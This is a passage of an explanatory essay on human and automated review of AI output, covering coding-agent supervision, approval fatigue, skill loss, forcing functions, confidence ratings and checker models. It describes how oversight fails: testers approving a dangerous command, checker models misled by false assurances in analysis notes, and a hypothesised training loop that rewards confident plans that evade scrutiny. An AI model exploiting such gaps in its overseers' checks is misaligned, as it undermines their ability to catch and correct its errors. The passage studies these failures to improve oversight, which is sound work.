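Tools can raise capacity as well. A tool that halves the time per review has the same effect as doubling the staff, so at 30% annual growth it delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito treats this as a bounded gain, but the models that speed up writing could also keep speeding up review. Suppose an office starts with twice the capacity it needs, its load grows by 30% a year, and better tools raise its capacity by 20% a year. The office becomes overloaded after almost nine years, compared with 2.6 if capacity stays flat.

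Naito replies that when a person is accountable, somebody must check the checker. How far that is true depends on how well models can check other models' work, but some tools need little trust. Avasthi suggests using programs to test whether a paper's statistics can be reproduced from its data, and handling papers faster when they come with their data and code. Honest authors would already have these, and faking them convincingly would take more effort than faking the text.

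### Would better models lighten the load?

Naito disputes the idea that more accurate models will leave reviewers with less to do. In his example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the numbers chosen. If the error rate dropped by three-quarters, harmful approvals would fall. The example also leaves out the benefits. If the applications are for new medicines, the agency may be approving three times as many useful ones.

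Greater accuracy could also let an institution check only a sample of outputs, as the clinic might when its model makes few errors. Sampling works better for a hospital using one model than for a journal, whose submissions come from thousands of strangers with different tools and motives. Many of the papers that trouble arXiv's moderators are also thin or repetitive rather than wrong, and a more accurate model would help an author split one study into four correct papers.

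The bottleneck does disappear where a machine can check the result. In some areas of mathematics, an author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies every step, regardless of how the author or a model found the proof or how many others arrived that week. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means, which is usually much quicker than checking a long argument. Someone must also decide, without help from the proof checker, whether the theorem is worth reading about.

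## Can people supervise AI agents, and does long use weaken their ability to do so?

A chatbot gives one answer at a time, but an AI agent may read forty files, change six of them and run a dozen commands before it reports back. Nobody can read all of that as fast as the agent produces it. More steps also mean more chances for error. If each of 50 steps independently has a 1% chance of error, about 40% of tasks will contain at least one, though agents do repair some of their own mistakes.

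Older automated systems worked within a fixed set of actions. Agents interpret vague instructions in everyday language, so their users also give up much of their control over the method, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out. The user now has two conflicting roles. As the client, she wants the task finished, but as the overseer, she has to keep deciding whether to let the agent continue.

### Nine approvals for one small change

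Suppose a programmer at the antibiotic clinic asks a coding agent to show each patient's latest kidney result beside the draft prescription. Her agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, which was the original default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The job might go like this:

| Stage | What she has to approve | What could be wrong |
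|---|---|---|
| Plan | A plan to find the latest kidney result and show it beside the dose (1 request) | The plan may leave something out |
| Edits | Changes to three files, one at a time (3 requests) | The code takes the first result in the record, which is the oldest |
| Tests | A command to run the tests (1 request) | Each invented patient in the tests has only one kidney result |
| Repair | An edit to fix a layout fault, then another test run (2 requests) | The edit may change code she has already checked |
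| Live data | A command to read records from the clinic's database (1 request) | The command may expose or alter real records |
| Handover | The finished change (1 request) | Any of the above |

The plan is right and the tests pass, but doctors will see an old result. The only sign of the mistake is a code edit that looks much like the others. The programmer also has to stay at her desk throughout. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission.

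The nine requests don't matter equally, because she can undo a bad edit much more easily than a bad command on live records. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) generally recommends requiring previews and explicit approval for high-impact actions, and having agents favor reversible steps, such as drafts and dry runs.

### Plans and passing tests as proof

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Within a working session, overseers develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention from approving many requests in a row. Over a longer period, they practice the underlying work less, so they get worse at judging it. The paper reports no new experiment and bases its argument on decades of automation research and a smaller number of recent studies of AI.

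*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 developers about how they kept control of coding agents. The developers put in most of their effort before and after the agent's work and rarely watched it while it worked. They listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, broke big jobs into small ones, and reviewed the finished code.

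Few developers could review everything, so they used shortcuts. Several judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When the work was unfamiliar, they often had to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and recalled, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

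Others were stricter. One read and approved every line of code that was part of a larger system, because colleagues would need to know how it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Of the 17 participants, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the sample leans towards one well-resourced company. Interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

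Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured that in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a fault that the checks didn't detect, like the clinic's outdated kidney result. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

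Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent almost twice as long on successful attempts (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the fault.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came immediately after a task with a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so they are tentative evidence that alertness fades quickly and too few to estimate the rate.

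Giving people more to read may not help them supervise agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the agent's account of its reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

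The timing of supervision may matter more. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate websites, using four arrangements. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the arrangements built around a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Working from a plan therefore seems to have lowered the error rate (p) more than it raised the catch rate (d).

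### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual requests without reading them.

They may well do so, but we can't tell from the 97% approval rate. If one request in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect overseer would approve 99%. The 3% that users reject could include nearly all the bad requests or almost none of them. Users may also reject plans more often than commands to run tests because plans raise questions of taste, such as how to organise the code.

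In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but so could the higher threshold for objecting that people sensibly adopt when errors are rare. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often testers refused safe commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who clicked faster saw more requests before that command appeared, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

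The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. A programmer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a week of her own work. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with "auto mode", in which a program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the program and a tester would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

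This is a company's test of its own product, and it leaves out how many safe commands auto mode blocks. But the comparison with careful human approval may make the old arrangement look better than it was, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission requests switched off.

### How careless approval could train the next model

Mitchell and colleagues think that poor oversight could also make later models harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings and often judge agents by whether users accept the work. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts her approval as success, training will favour smooth plans over ones that invite scrutiny, and the next overseer will have less information for judging them.

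The approval rate is a poor guide here because it rises both when the model makes fewer faults and when the overseer misses more of them. If she never rejects a good plan, she approves a share of 1 − p × d, where p is the share of plans that are faulty and d is the share of faulty plans she catches. Suppose 10% of plans are faulty and she catches 60% of those. She then approves 94% of all plans. A new version of the model that makes half as many faults raises her approvals to 97%. So does a version that makes just as many faults but describes its plans so confidently that she catches only half as many.

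This loop is still a hypothesis. Parts of it have evidence, such as the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people rated flattering replies more highly, but nobody seems to have shown that careless approvals make a coding agent harder to supervise. Developers can weaken the loop by training on something other than approval, such as whether the code later broke. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers are moving from human feedback to feedback from other models, which would give people's corrections less influence. That shift would also reduce the effect of careless approvals.

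### How much time does supervision take?

Anthropic's paper on its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

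Staff have turned to what the report calls "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents. In *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, Neely (2026) reports that the share of the company's agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. This figure counts agents' sessions, not employees' hours, and combines checking with other work, so it doesn't measure how much of a person's day goes on supervision.

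Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for people. The figure doesn't measure how much of their time people spend answering agents. Neely notes that if the clock keeps running overnight, an employee who goes home to sleep counts as a bottleneck.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, and if so, a queue of waiting agents is no reason for anyone to approve faster.

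### Losing a skill and never learning it

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the long-term problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators keep the skill to take over through practice, but automation removes that practice, so the more reliably the machine works, the less prepared they are when it fails. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators to monitor an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

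There is still little direct evidence that AI causes such a loss. Sánchez searched for studies of doctors' unaided performance after using AI and found one, by Budzyń and colleagues. It covers 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some procedures without it.

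Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for other factors.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so the drop may have another cause. For example, the patients who had unaided procedures might have been healthier in the later period. The study also doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or whether the doctors lost an ability or just the habit of looking carefully.

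Even if the loss is real, it might be worth accepting. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If a hospital had either of those gains with AI and the 6-point loss without it, using AI in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures would lead it to find adenomas in more patients overall. This estimate is rough because the trials began from different detection rates. In the trial with the larger gain, the extra adenomas were mostly small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

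In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment on learning, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill an overseer needs. The assistant also didn't make people reliably faster.

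This is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it shows that the programmers learned less of a new skill, not that they lost an old one. The quiz came soon after a short task, so it didn't measure what they would have known after a year. The assistant was also a chatbot, not an agent that did the whole job. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

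Evidence from brain recordings is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. A natural explanation is that people do less mental work when a machine does some of it, but that alone doesn't show that their abilities have weakened. Only 18 participants came back for a later session in which the researchers swapped the conditions, too few to settle whether any effect lasts.

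People's own accounts suggest a loss of skill but can't establish one either. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that "my coding skills are getting rusty". Some Anthropic engineers say that junior colleagues bring them fewer questions now that they can ask Claude. This might slow the juniors' learning, or it might mean they get good answers sooner.

The experiment with hidden faults is a modest test of whether long use makes people worse at overseeing AI agents. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Frequent users might have done worse if heavy use had badly damaged their ability to oversee, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Better programmers may also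 use agents more, in which case their skill would hide some of any damage.

It may also be too early to tell whether long use weakens people's ability to supervise coding agents, because the agents are recent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users already spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Bainbridge's argument is most worrying for people who have never done the work without agents.

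### Is approving every step the wrong job?

Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, thinks people who approve an AI agent's actions gradually stop paying attention. In Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026), he compares them to a hospital worker who runs to every alarm on her first day and gradually stops responding because nearly all of them are false. He would limit what each agent can do, record its actions and keep a named person responsible for it. Amazon has a financial interest in this view because it sells AI agents, and customers would buy fewer if a person had to approve every step. But Anthropic's experiment and the studies of fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues cite also support his view. Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals include asking for fewer approvals, so their position is closer to Brandwine's than the slogans on each side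 suggest.

Supervision can move from approving individual commands to overseeing the whole task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on an older theory by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Approving commands is a small part of that role. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four agents at once without approving their steps, though he still checks work himself when it will affect other teams.

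The clinic's programmer could work this way too. She could agree on a plan with the agent, block its access to the live database, and test the finished screen with an invented patient who has several kidney results. That test would expose a mistake she might have missed in all nine approvals.

She could also examine a random sample of the agent's work closely, but this would give little protection against rare disasters. If one command in 10,000 would destroy patient records, a sample of 300 has about a 97% chance of containing none. Limits on what the agent can do are more useful against such dangers than inspection afterwards.

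People can help while an agent is working. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. But supervision also brought new risks, because people tended to focus on part of the screen and miss what was happening elsewhere.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to its summary, published by the Social Science Research Council, overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small error grows. The research group argues that institutions should share this work instead of leaving it to each user.

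Some lost skills may not matter. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee tests that captured everything the designer wanted. They could change the tests and have the AI write the program again. On this view, forgetting how to write Python is no worse than forgetting how to do long division.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts. This difference matters most when an action is hard to undo, and less when the agent produces a draft that somebody will test before use.

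Good tests also depend on knowledge that the developer's proposal takes for granted. The clinic's tests passed because every invented patient had a single kidney result. To write a better test, the programmer needs to know that real patients have several results and that the doctor needs the newest, but she doesn't need to remember how to sort a list in Python.

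## Which changes make review work, and how can one tell?

A sign telling doctors to be suspicious would probably raise their catch rate (d), but it would also raise their false override rate (f). A change is worth making only if it corrects more errors than it introduces and the clinic has time for it.

### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the best-known test of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some workers saw each suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it or give their own answer first, and the rest had no AI.

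| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right (implied by the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. It barely changed the overall score, apparently because people also took less of the AI's good advice. On these figures, forcing does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is approximate because the percentages are rounded.

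Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing might mostly help people who enjoy hard thinking, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* repeats this as an established finding. Whether the results support it depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got better at choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement (from 2% to 11%), while the others improved only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at spotting the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others.

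Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. They tested two forcing questions, one about the plan's assumptions and one about what would happen if a key step changed. The assumptions question reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort, and using both questions seemed no better and possibly worse. Users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the less effective question. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggest that timing matters too. Forced pauses reduced overreliance when people's trust in the AI was high. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds didn't make people more willing to accept good advice.

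Forcing doesn't always help. Answering first had no clear benefit in the heart-sound trial, and *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing may sometimes worsen automation bias. Another review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists forcing among the methods with a positive effect but cites only one study for this.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, gives one reason forcing might disappoint. People spend longer thinking, but the software still explains only its own recommendation. He would prefer software that helps people weigh the options they have in mind. It would show a doctor considering the standard dose that the kidney result is evidence against it.

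An experiment on mental health emergencies gives some support for leaving more of the decision to people. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased recommendations influenced participants' choices, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the AI only flagged a risk of violence.

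The weakest kind of forcing is a compulsory approval button. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool for reviewing scientific literature that won't continue until the researcher approves each stage. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of 63 users reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked further. That attitude could undermine the checkpoints, but the survey didn't record how carefully users had checked anything, so it doesn't show that the checkpoints failed.

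### Explanations that are quicker to check than the task

An explanation helps a reviewer if checking it takes much less effort than redoing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations didn't reduce the share of wrong answers that people accepted in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because checking a proposed route there is much less work than finding one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow and when they were paid more for right answers.

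A bonus made no difference in Beck's experiment with emissions figures, though, and mazes are unusual because anyone can see whether a route reaches the exit. In the clinic, a doctor can check a dose in seconds if it links to the latest kidney result, but checking a paragraph that defends the whole diagnosis takes her longer.

Longer explanations can still help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, radiologists were more accurate when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses. But accuracy combines d and f. If a model is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades doctors to agree with it will raise their accuracy while making its errors harder to catch. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in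 which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model was.

### Showing doubt, and sending only doubtful cases to people

A model could also give each draft a probability of being right, so that the doctor knows which drafts to check most carefully. The probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that drafts rated 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time. They also need to vary between drafts. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a model that rates every draft 96% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor choose which to check.

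If the ratings do separate good drafts from bad ones, the doctor can review only the doubtful ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and she catches 60% of the errors she sees and spoils 2% of the right drafts:

| What she reviews | Errors she sees | Errors she corrects | Drafts she spoils | Wrong drafts left in the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 40 | 24 | 19 | 35 |
| The 100 most doubtful, with informative ratings | 30 | 18 | 1 | 23 |
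| The 100 most doubtful, with uninformative ratings | 4 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

With informative ratings, she does a tenth of the work and leaves fewer errors. She might do even better than the table shows, because nearly a third of the drafts she sees are wrong, and people catch more errors when errors are common. But the ten errors in the drafts she isn't sent reach patients unreviewed, so the clinic should also check a sample of the drafts the model rates as safe. Choosing how many drafts to send her involves the same tradeoff as setting Penda's alert thresholds.

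Confidence ratings are more informative from some models than from others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject recommendations and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Google's Gemma 3 averaged 76 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 91 when it rightly accepted one, a difference that a clinic could use to choose which judgments a person should check. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next averaged 94 and 95, so sending its least confident judgments to a person would have caught few of its mistakes.

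### Training, rotation and protected time

There is little evidence that training helps reviewers, though it is popular with managers. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still harmed the reasoning of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. A simple warning may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which 616 people classified images of tissue samples, in most groups first with an AI's help and then alone. Warning people that the AI could err reduced how much of its bias they picked up. The task was simple and invented, and the unaided stage came soon after the aided one, so the result doesn't show whether a warning still works after a year of daily use.

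Training can also lower f. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a programme based on watching others that reduced people's biases and made them more willing to take advice. That would be an improvement if the advice is mostly good.

Choosing experienced reviewers may be more effective than training new ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy about as much for students (13.0 percentage points) as for all participants, students included (13.4 points). Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the 4.8-point drop for all participants.

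Nobody seems to have run a trial of rotation or protected time for people who review AI outputs. The case for rotation rests on evidence such as Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused a dangerous command less often after approving dozens of requests. Patent examiners did worse work when they had fewer hours per application, which is a reason to protect reviewers' time. Reviewers could also use some of that time to do cases without AI, to keep up the skills they need for reviewing.

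Extra review time catches few additional errors when errors are rare. Suppose doubling the doctor's time from one minute per draft to two raises her catch rate from 60% to 75%. With 40 errors in 1,000 drafts, she catches six more of them for nearly 17 hours of extra work, or almost three hours per error. That is worthwhile if the error is a dangerous overdose, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. She would need much less extra time per error if she spent it only on doubtful drafts.

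### Letting a second model check the first

A second model can read every draft and doesn't get tired, but it too can reject good work. Chen and colleagues had their five models check 19 restaurant recommendations, each of which had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Each recommendation had a correct version and a version that broke one requirement, and the accompanying customer reviews always included one that exposed the error.

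The researchers also varied the record of how an assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. Some versions had no record, while the most elaborate listed eight steps and, for wrong recommendations, included a false statement that the assistant had double-checked the requirement that the recommendation broke. Across 4,551 judgments, the elaborate records did not fool the models checking the recommendations. The models caught 99.3% of errors when there was no record and all of them with the most elaborate one.

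But they also rejected more correct recommendations, from 39% with no record to 60% with the most elaborate. Qwen3-Next's rate rose from 58% to 96%. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 rose from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%, increases small enough to be due to chance. Many of the wrong rejections happened because the checker couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review fixed that and cut Qwen3-Next's wrong rejections under the most elaborate record from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the three models not made by Anthropic rejected more good work as the record grew longer.

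Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed record is worth including only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. But half of the recommendations in their study were wrong. If only 4% were wrong, as in the clinic, and the rates of missed errors and false alarms stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 360 times as bad. A checker with those rates would also send 576 of the 960 correct drafts back to the doctor, which defeats much of the purpose of having it.

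These figures come from 19 tasks and from models that developers have since improved on. The errors were also easy to find, because the proof was always on the page. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested a harder task, in which models looked for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. The researchers falsified some of the notes. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the share of real flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that the check was missing did little harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

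The two experiments are compatible. Chen's models could detect a false claim by reading a restaurant review, whereas Liu and Gao's had to work out what the code did. People are also bad at noticing what a machine fails to flag, so in the clinic, "no drug interactions found" may need more checking than "possible drug interaction".

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success by having a model check each note against the code separately and then showing it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

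An obvious objection is that somebody has to check the checker, and then somebody has to check that person. But a fallible checker can still help if it makes different mistakes from the first reviewer. If the doctor catches a share d₁ of errors and a model independently catches d₂, together they catch

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

A doctor and a model that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they missed exactly the same errors.

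It is hard to make two checks independent of each other. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers' overall refusal rate implies that they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the automatic program missed if the two checks were independent, but they caught only 6. The commands that the program missed were evidently harder for people to spot too. As McDermid and colleagues warned, two models trained on similar data may also miss the same things.

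A clinic is more likely to catch a model's mistakes if the checker has different information or uses a different method. A simple program that calculates the dose from the patient's age, weight and kidney test result will make mistakes, but it is unlikely to make the same ones as a language model. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the first model's account of its work before the checker sees it, which should also make the two less likely to be wrong about the same cases.

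The regress also stops sooner than the objection suggests. The clinic only needs to test the first two checkers now and then, on drafts whose right answers it already knows, rather than add a third checker for every draft.

### Oversight as a job with its own staff

Most of these remedies concern one reviewer looking at one output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues describe the organisation that reviewer needs around her. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, even a conscientious doctor isn't providing effective oversight if she signs every draft without preventing any harm.

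They separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The clinic's task layer consists of prescribing, the model, the staff who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer has a task of its own, which is to reduce the risks of prescribing this way, and it needs its own staff, tools and rules. Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into at least three levels, which might look like this at the clinic:

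| Level | Who might do it | What they watch | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reviewing doctor | Each draft | That prescription |
| Systemic | A senior pharmacist and the programmer | Errors and rejections over several months | The screen, the model, staffing or training |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Whether the clinic meets its legal and contractual duties | Whether and how the clinic may use the system |

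The framework is most useful after something has gone wrong. Gaube and colleagues list what an overseer needs, and each missing item calls for a different repair. Suppose the doctor approved the standard dose for the woman with poor kidneys. If the kidney result wasn't on the doctor's screen, the programmer should add it. If it was there but the doctor didn't notice it, the display or her workload may need to change. If she noticed it but didn't know that it called for a lower dose, she needs training. If she knew this but lacked the authority or time to change the prescription, more training wouldn't help.

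Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case had two official overseers, and filling in the form revealed a risk that each would leave the work to the other. Nobody has yet shown that organisations that fill in the form have fewer accidents.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends at least as much on relationships between people as on the design of the system. She means relationships among the professionals who use the system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. A doctor who is unsure about a dose might once have asked a colleague. If the software gives her a confident answer, she may not ask, and neither of them learns anything. If the screen is showing an old kidney result, a doctor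 who knows the programmer can tell him, but one who doesn't may just learn to ignore that part of the screen.

I find this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Banks draws on research into how professionals develop expertise by interacting with one another, and on experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a relationship. Those experiments were about personal quarrels, not doctors consulting each other. Penda's coaching by respected colleagues also fits the argument, but the software was being changed at about the same time. A clinic could test the idea by having some teams meet weekly to discuss the drafts they rejected, then comparing their d and f with those of other teams.

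### Measuring review with planted errors

To measure d, a clinic can put known errors into some drafts and count how many the doctor corrects. To measure f, it needs drafts that it knows are right, and it counts how many of those she spoils. The number of planted errors it needs is about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²

where m is the margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a catch rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 errors. A margin of 5 points takes about 370. Measuring a false override rate near 2% to within 1 point takes about 750 correct drafts.

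Comparing two ways of working takes more planted errors. If a new screen raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the clinic needs about 150 planted errors with each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A busy manager might try about 20, and the result could easily favor the worse screen.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent, as they would be if the clinic were studying a single doctor. To learn about its doctors in general, the clinic has to allow for some being better than others. If each doctor sees ten planted errors and results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, the clinic needs about 175 planted errors instead of 92, spread over 18 doctors.

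Planted errors don't show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, so they can't establish by themselves whether review is worthwhile. To find out, the clinic can save each real draft before and after the doctor reviews it, then have two specialists judge a random sample of both versions without knowing which is which. The difference in errors is what the doctor contributed, and no patient has to go without a review. Testing whether patients end up healthier would take a randomised comparison, probably with tens of thousands of patients, as at Penda.

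### The risks of planting errors in live work

The worst risk is that a planted error reaches a patient. Suppose the clinic plants 92 wrong doses in real patients' drafts and the doctor misses 37. The software is supposed to withdraw each of those before the pharmacy sees it. If it fails once in 1,000 times, there is nearly a 4% chance that a patient gets a dose the clinic made wrong on purpose. Using invented patients avoids almost all of this risk, provided their records look real enough to fool the doctor.

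Planting errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, partly because screeners who occasionally find something stay more alert. The catch rate for fakes may therefore be higher than the rate at which screeners would catch real weapons if no fakes were planted. The clinic could keep this effect small by planting only one error in every 200 drafts, but then it would need 18,400 drafts to reach 92 errors. At 100 drafts a day, that would take about six months, and the model may well have changed by then.

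The planted errors have to resemble real ones too. Beck's workers were far better at catching typos than errors of understanding, so a manager who plants typos will overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors. The clinic should copy errors that pharmacists and patients have reported, though this leaves out kinds nobody has noticed yet.

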